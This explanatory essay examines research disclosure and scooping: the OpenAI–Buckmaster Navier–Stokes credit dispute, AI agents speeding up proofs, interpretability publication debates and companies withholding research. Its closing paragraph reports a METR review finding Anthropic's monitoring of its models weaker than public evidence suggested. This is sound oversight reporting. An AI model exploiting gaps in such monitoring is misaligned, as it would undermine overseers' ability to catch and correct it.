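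### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A $1 million Millennium Prize problem asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the company's version of the events.

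Twelve hours earlier, according to Quanta Magazine, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced a related result with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic. They had found that the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction, can also break down under a smooth force. The two say they worked together privately, not on behalf of their employers.

According to Willison's summary in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the pair had worked on such problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had their breakthrough on August 15. Buckmaster says rumours about them had reached OpenAI by early September. On September 3, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician there that the pair would publish soon. By Buckmaster's account, the mathematician replied that details would help OpenAI avoid competing with them.

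On September 6 OpenAI told Buckmaster about its own proof. The proof's use of a smooth force alarmed Buckmaster, who knew of almost nobody else trying that route. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI concentrated on forcing after hearing of the pair's work. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts the pair had put into Codex, and says OpenAI did not answer. Buckmaster does not claim to know that OpenAI used their data.

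OpenAI agrees that a rumour started its effort. It says its researchers heard on September 1 that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. They had also just seen a large improvement in a model they were training, so they set it to work on all the open Millennium problems. Different groups of AI agents received different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, with and without a force. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a breakdown in the Euler equations with no force, and OpenAI moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes.

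OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and says that the proofs differ significantly. It said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but considered this unlikely. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) called this OpenAI's initial account and found no evidence that the pair's private work had trained the model.

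They also disagree about how OpenAI handled the overlap. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. OpenAI says it offered to publish at the same time and to recognise the pair's priority. At the time, OpenAI believed that the pair too had solved Navier–Stokes. It has since acknowledged that they were first to solve the Euler problem with a force.

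The choice of approach doesn't show who is right. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the forcing approach, as Scientific American explained, and the official statement of the problem includes versions with a force. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found the idea without the pair's drafts. But an approach that anyone can find may attract little attention until someone hears that it works.

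OpenAI's reason for trying the problem is less disputed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote after hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem, "We were curious if ours could do it too." This is unusually direct evidence for the second claim, since news of a rival's success drew a well-equipped team to the same kind of problem. The new model was also part of the reason, so OpenAI might have tried soon anyway.

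### Why a rumour is not a public note

The rumour led OpenAI to think that the pair had a Navier–Stokes proof, and OpenAI learned only on September 6 that they had solved the Euler problem instead. One sentence in a public note in August could have corrected this for every reader. But rivals would also have learned from the note that a smooth force worked for Euler, a valuable hint about Navier–Stokes, so it might have attracted more competition than the rumour did.

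Such a note would at least have left a dated record. A rival who used it could have cited it, and readers could have compared it with the rival's proof. After a rumour, outsiders can't check who had heard what, so people end up arguing about private emails, phone calls and training data. A public note therefore protects credit better than a rumour does, even when it doesn't prevent duplication.

Researchers who post a note also choose what to reveal and when. Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to wait for a readable paper, but they published sooner once the rumour spread. Buckmaster apologised for the quality of the write-ups and blamed outside pressure. Fear of being scooped seems to have rushed the work here, as it did in the studies of structural biologists. A computer had already checked the pair's main results, though, so the haste damaged the explanation more than the mathematics.

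Private contact worked better for the groups studying inoculation prompting than for Buckmaster and OpenAI. Those groups had comparable results and no prize to divide. Buckmaster and OpenAI spoke after OpenAI had finished its proof and while Alpöge worked for OpenAI's main competitor. By September 3, when the OpenAI mathematician wrote about avoiding competition, OpenAI's agents had been working for about two days.

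Information also flowed from outside researchers into a lab's tools, the opposite direction from an interim update. Outsiders who use such tools may worry about revealing unfinished work to a potential competitor. Even if OpenAI never saw the drafts, this worry could lead researchers to say less in public or keep their best ideas out of the tools.

### How AI agents change the pace

OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after they started, and another model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a program that checks every step. OpenAI, a rival, therefore had a checked proof within five days of hearing a rumour. In the studies of structural biologists, even a project with a likely rival took months.

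The agents solved a problem that had been open for decades, in less time than most researchers need to plan a project. The rumour contained no method, so they did more than copy quickly. Copying was already fast in 2024, when Kissane and colleagues released their own crosscoder two days after Anthropic's note.

The group that found the proof this quickly had about 10,000 agents running at once. OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Mills, and estimated that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science. A lab could respond this way to an outsider's note, but few outsiders could afford to do the same. For now, posting early is therefore riskier for an outsider than for a lab if the outsider is working on a problem that a lab's agents can attack.

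There is much less evidence about the pace of interpretability research. Tigges and colleagues had agents run experiments on neurons, and Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to help choose which neurons to test, but neither team compared its speed with people working without agents. The test on 23 models appeared 18 days after Goodfire's paper. The test's summary doesn't mention agents, and a small team could probably have run it in that time without them.

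Mathematics also suits agents unusually well because Lean can check their proofs, whereas no program can decide whether a neuron really has one main function. Agents could label a million neurons quickly, but researchers would still have to agree on what the labels mean. After a disclosure, the time to a rival's first interpretability result may therefore shrink faster than the time to one that people trust.

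Under the model by Bobtcheff and colleagues, faster rivals would lead authors to publish sooner, which would lower the quality of papers. In the earlier example, an author whose single rival has breakthroughs at a rate of 0.5 a year publishes after one year. If agents raise that rate to 10 a year, the author publishes when 1/m − 0.5 = 10, after about 35 days. With quality proportional to working time, the paper is about a tenth as good.

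But agents can help with the polishing too. If they make it 20 times as fast, the paper written in 35 days is almost twice as good as the one that used to take a year. The outcome depends on whether agents speed up explanation as much as discovery. They didn't for Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had their Euler proof confirmed in Lean a week after the breakthrough but were still trying to make it readable to other mathematicians more than two weeks later.

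## What researchers say about sharing early, being scooped and holding back

Buckmaster's complaint about OpenAI is unusual because researchers rarely describe in public how news of a rival's work changed their plans. No one appears to have surveyed AI safety researchers about this. Most of the testimony comes from comments under blog posts, advice to newcomers, a debate about whether interpretability research is safe to publish, and what staff have told journalists.

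### Readers on the usefulness of notes

The clearest endorsement came from a reader of the progress update that Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted in April 2024. The reader wrote that such updates, from Google DeepMind and from Anthropic, were "very useful for organizing work in this space", and liked having both short summaries and detailed write-ups. This comes close to the first claim, since organising work presumably includes deciding who does what. But the reader didn't name a project that anyone had started, changed or dropped, and people who comment on a post are more likely than other readers to have found it useful.

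Other comments on the same update show how discussing a note can save work. In one experiment, Smith kept an SAE's learned features but used a more powerful algorithm to calculate their strengths. A reader guessed that the resulting improvement came from uninterpretable adjustments to weakly active features, and suggested a way to test this. A team member replied that they had already run comparisons that counted against the guess, and admitted that the post might have left out too much detail. A reader who investigated without asking could have repeated those comparisons.

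The same reply explains why a lab researcher posted. The team hadn't invented the algorithm, but it was "spreading the word" because it thought the idea deserved more exploration. The lab was deliberately trying to draw people to a subject, as the second claim predicts, but it hoped for help rather than a race.

There are few named examples of outsiders who changed course, and nearly all of them moved towards a subject. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues credited Conjecture's report with motivating their work on SAEs. No outsider seems to have written publicly that they dropped a project because a lab's note showed the lab was already working on it.

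Cases in which researchers drop an idea after reading a lab's note could still be common. Someone who does this has nothing to publish and little reason to mention it, whereas two teams that duplicate each other's work each have a paper and usually cite the other. Suppose that 30 outsiders drop an idea after reading a note, while 10 carry on and duplicate the lab's work. If one of the 30 and five of the 10 write about what happened, anyone counting these accounts would conclude that duplication was five times as common as dropping the idea, when dropping the idea was actually three times as common as duplication.

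The accounts that researchers do write have their own biases. An outsider who wants a job at a lab has a reason to praise its posts, and someone who was tired of a project may later say they dropped it because of competition. Fellowship programs could collect better evidence by asking all their applicants which ideas they had considered and dropped in the past year, and why. That would reach people who had left a subject as well as those who had stayed, while they still remembered their reasons.

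### What newcomers hear about scooping

Neel Nanda leads an AI safety team at Google DeepMind and has mentored about 50 junior researchers. Nanda's guide *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then doing practice projects of one to five days before working up to full projects. Nanda favours the small projects because they give fast feedback, but they also limit what a beginner can lose to a competitor. Someone whose five-day project duplicates a lab's work still gets the practice, which was the main purpose, and loses only five days, compared with the 1.8 years that Hill and Stein's structural biologists typically had at stake.

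The fear makes more sense once a newcomer starts a full project and needs a paper to get a job, because in structural biology being scooped hurt novices more than veterans. Nanda's general career advice, which includes writing publicly and contacting researchers whose work one admires, may also help. A public post records that its author had an idea by a certain date, and a message to someone at a lab can reveal an overlap before either side has spent months on the work. Writing publicly has evidently worked well for Nanda, who once set out to write a blog post a day for a month and whose early posts helped to start the field, but people for whom it led to nothing are less likely to be giving advice.

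Nanda's students also have an advantage over other outsiders, because their mentor works at a lab and sometimes comments on other labs' drafts. A newcomer without such a mentor depends much more on what the labs post.

Some readers are too early in their training to worry about being scooped. In a comment on the guide, a recent graduate asked how long to spend choosing a research agenda before learning the basics it would require. For someone at that stage, a lab's statement of priorities matters more than a note on a particular experiment, because it can influence which branch of the field they train for. Choosing the wrong branch would also set them back more than having a practice project scooped.

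When interpretability researchers have done overlapping work, their public accounts of it are mostly friendly, including those of the two SAE papers in 2023 and the parallel work on shrinkage in 2024. But both sides in these cases had something to publish. A student who abandoned a half-finished thesis chapter after being scooped might describe the experience differently, and would be less likely to have a paper to describe it in.

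### Time, and weak results taken as settled

An informal note takes less work than a paper, but the format that the reader praised in Google DeepMind's update required the team to write everything up twice, once briefly and once in full. Answering questions also takes time. Notes are quick to produce partly because researchers can leave out checks. In the comments, the team explained that it hadn't run a proper blinded comparison of how readable Smith's results were because this would have taken too long. Readers who want to rely on the result then have to do the checking themselves.

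Readers sometimes take early results too seriously, as Sharkey found with Conjecture's estimate of 100,000 features. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has no standard system for auditing experiments, even for finished papers. They cite two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for the results to be compared.

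If researchers can't easily reconcile two papers, they will have more trouble with two notes that leave out half the method. This is an argument for labelling notes clearly and releasing the code, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind have sometimes done. It also weakens the case for steering outsiders away from a lab's subject. When nobody can audit a result from the write-up alone, one of the few ways to check it is for a second team to work on the same question. Lan and colleagues propose that researchers develop guidelines by continuously reviewing one another's work, and researchers already do a little of this in the exchanges under the labs' posts.

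### The worry about capabilities

Some researchers object to publishing for a different reason, which applies more to good results than to weak ones. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether interpretability findings could help capabilities research, which makes models more powerful, more than they help alignment. They wrote that a basic discovery about how neural networks work often suggests new ways to improve them. They saw no general answer, and thought the decision to publish should depend mainly on how easily a piece of work would help alignment compared with how much it could help capabilities.

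A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued for more caution about publishing. The commenter said that improving a model seems easier than understanding it and that capabilities research attracts far more people, attention and money, so a finding equally useful for alignment and capabilities will probably do more for capabilities. The commenter added that if the purpose of publishing is to recruit people to alignment, the field could do that more safely through invitation-only workshops.

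On LessWrong, another reader doubted that interpretability deserved special treatment. In this reader's view, researchers who strongly suspect that a result would advance capabilities should perhaps withhold it, as the reader believed some nuclear researchers had once done. But the reader based this on a general rule against advancing capabilities, which applies equally to all research, and saw no reason to think interpretability was especially likely to break that rule.

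The debate began with H3, short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos", a paper that some people on Twitter saw as a capabilities advance resulting from interpretability. Chan later played down its importance in a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about the paper. Several earlier capabilities papers had also credited interpretability, but as far as Chan knew, none of that work had contributed to the best models, and no real advance had lasted as models grew. Chan attributed this to a general pattern in which nearly all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks fail in the same way. When asked for exceptions besides attention, Chan listed a few, such as better ways of representing each word's position in a text.

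Chan didn't conclude that researchers should publish everything. Lasting advances are so rare that each harmless paper is little evidence about the risk, while a single exception could matter a great deal. If, to use invented numbers, one interpretability note in 500 led to a lasting advance, there would be a 90 percent chance that the first 50 notes led to none. At a rate of one in 100, that chance would still be 60 percent, so 50 harmless notes are only weak evidence for the lower rate.

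*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, takes a very different view of the record. It credits sustained study of attention, including the odd cases where models pay heavy attention to unimportant words, with "numerous fundamental improvements". The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the essay counts informal analysis guided by intuition as interpretability, while Chan was discussing papers that explicitly credited earlier interpretability work. The essay also urges researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to better models, the kind of finding that worried Hobbhahn and Chan's more cautious readers.

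One supporter of interpretability research has suggested a compromise in which people at different organisations promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities, then share freely among themselves. Members could avoid duplicating one another's work, but everyone else would have less to go on than they do now and would be more likely to spend months on something members had already tried. Newcomers would be worst off, since they haven't yet had a chance to earn anyone's trust.

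### What the companies hold back

Companies also withhold research for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publication. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI were held back for six months. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had withheld work that showed its own models performing worse or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. DeepMind responded that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community.

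Six months is a long wait in interpretability research. If Google DeepMind had held its April 2024 paper on gated SAEs until October, Anthropic could not have used it in its June comparison of methods, and other teams working on shrinkage might have spent the summer reinventing the method. Nothing suggests that the rules would have covered that paper, though. Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted its long statement of new priorities eight months after the Financial Times story, so the rules evidently did not stop its informal notes, but outsiders can't tell whether they changed what the notes included.

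In January 2026 Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described the same trend across the industry, with companies keeping private the research they might once have shared and ideas spreading more slowly as a result. There is some evidence that secrecy also harms the companies. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reports an analysis by the data company Zeki, which found that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive.

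Other causes seem at least as likely. Five current and former employees told Nolan about large cash offers from rivals, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. That list does not include publication rules, though a former engineer said people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and then found themselves building products. Anthropic had a hiring ratio of 22 to 1 and took a quarter of the people who left DeepMind, even though it also keeps much of its research private.

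Anthropic has let outside evaluators see some of what it keeps private, and their reports give the public an outline of it. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents. Not all such reports are redacted this heavily. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, redacted information was important to the conclusions only where METR pointed this out in the report.

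Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares Anthropic's public and private accounts. The company's public risk report of August 2026 described a large speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

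The public sentence was true on the company's central estimate, but it gave outsiders a poor idea of how much AI speeds up the lab's work. Suppose a project would take either side a year without AI. The lab would finish in about nine months at a factor of 1.3, and in about six at 1.97. An outsider who assumed the lower figure could start the project at the same time as the lab, expecting to publish first in eight months, but at the higher figure the lab would finish two months earlier. The factor describes Anthropic's research as a whole, so the figure for interpretability could be higher or lower.

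Withheld evidence can also mislead outsiders about which problems still need work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of another part of the August report. They worked only from the internal version, and Anthropic removed nothing from their review, though it could have vetoed or redacted it. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who saw only the public version might reasonably have decided that Anthropic needed little help with monitoring and worked on something else.
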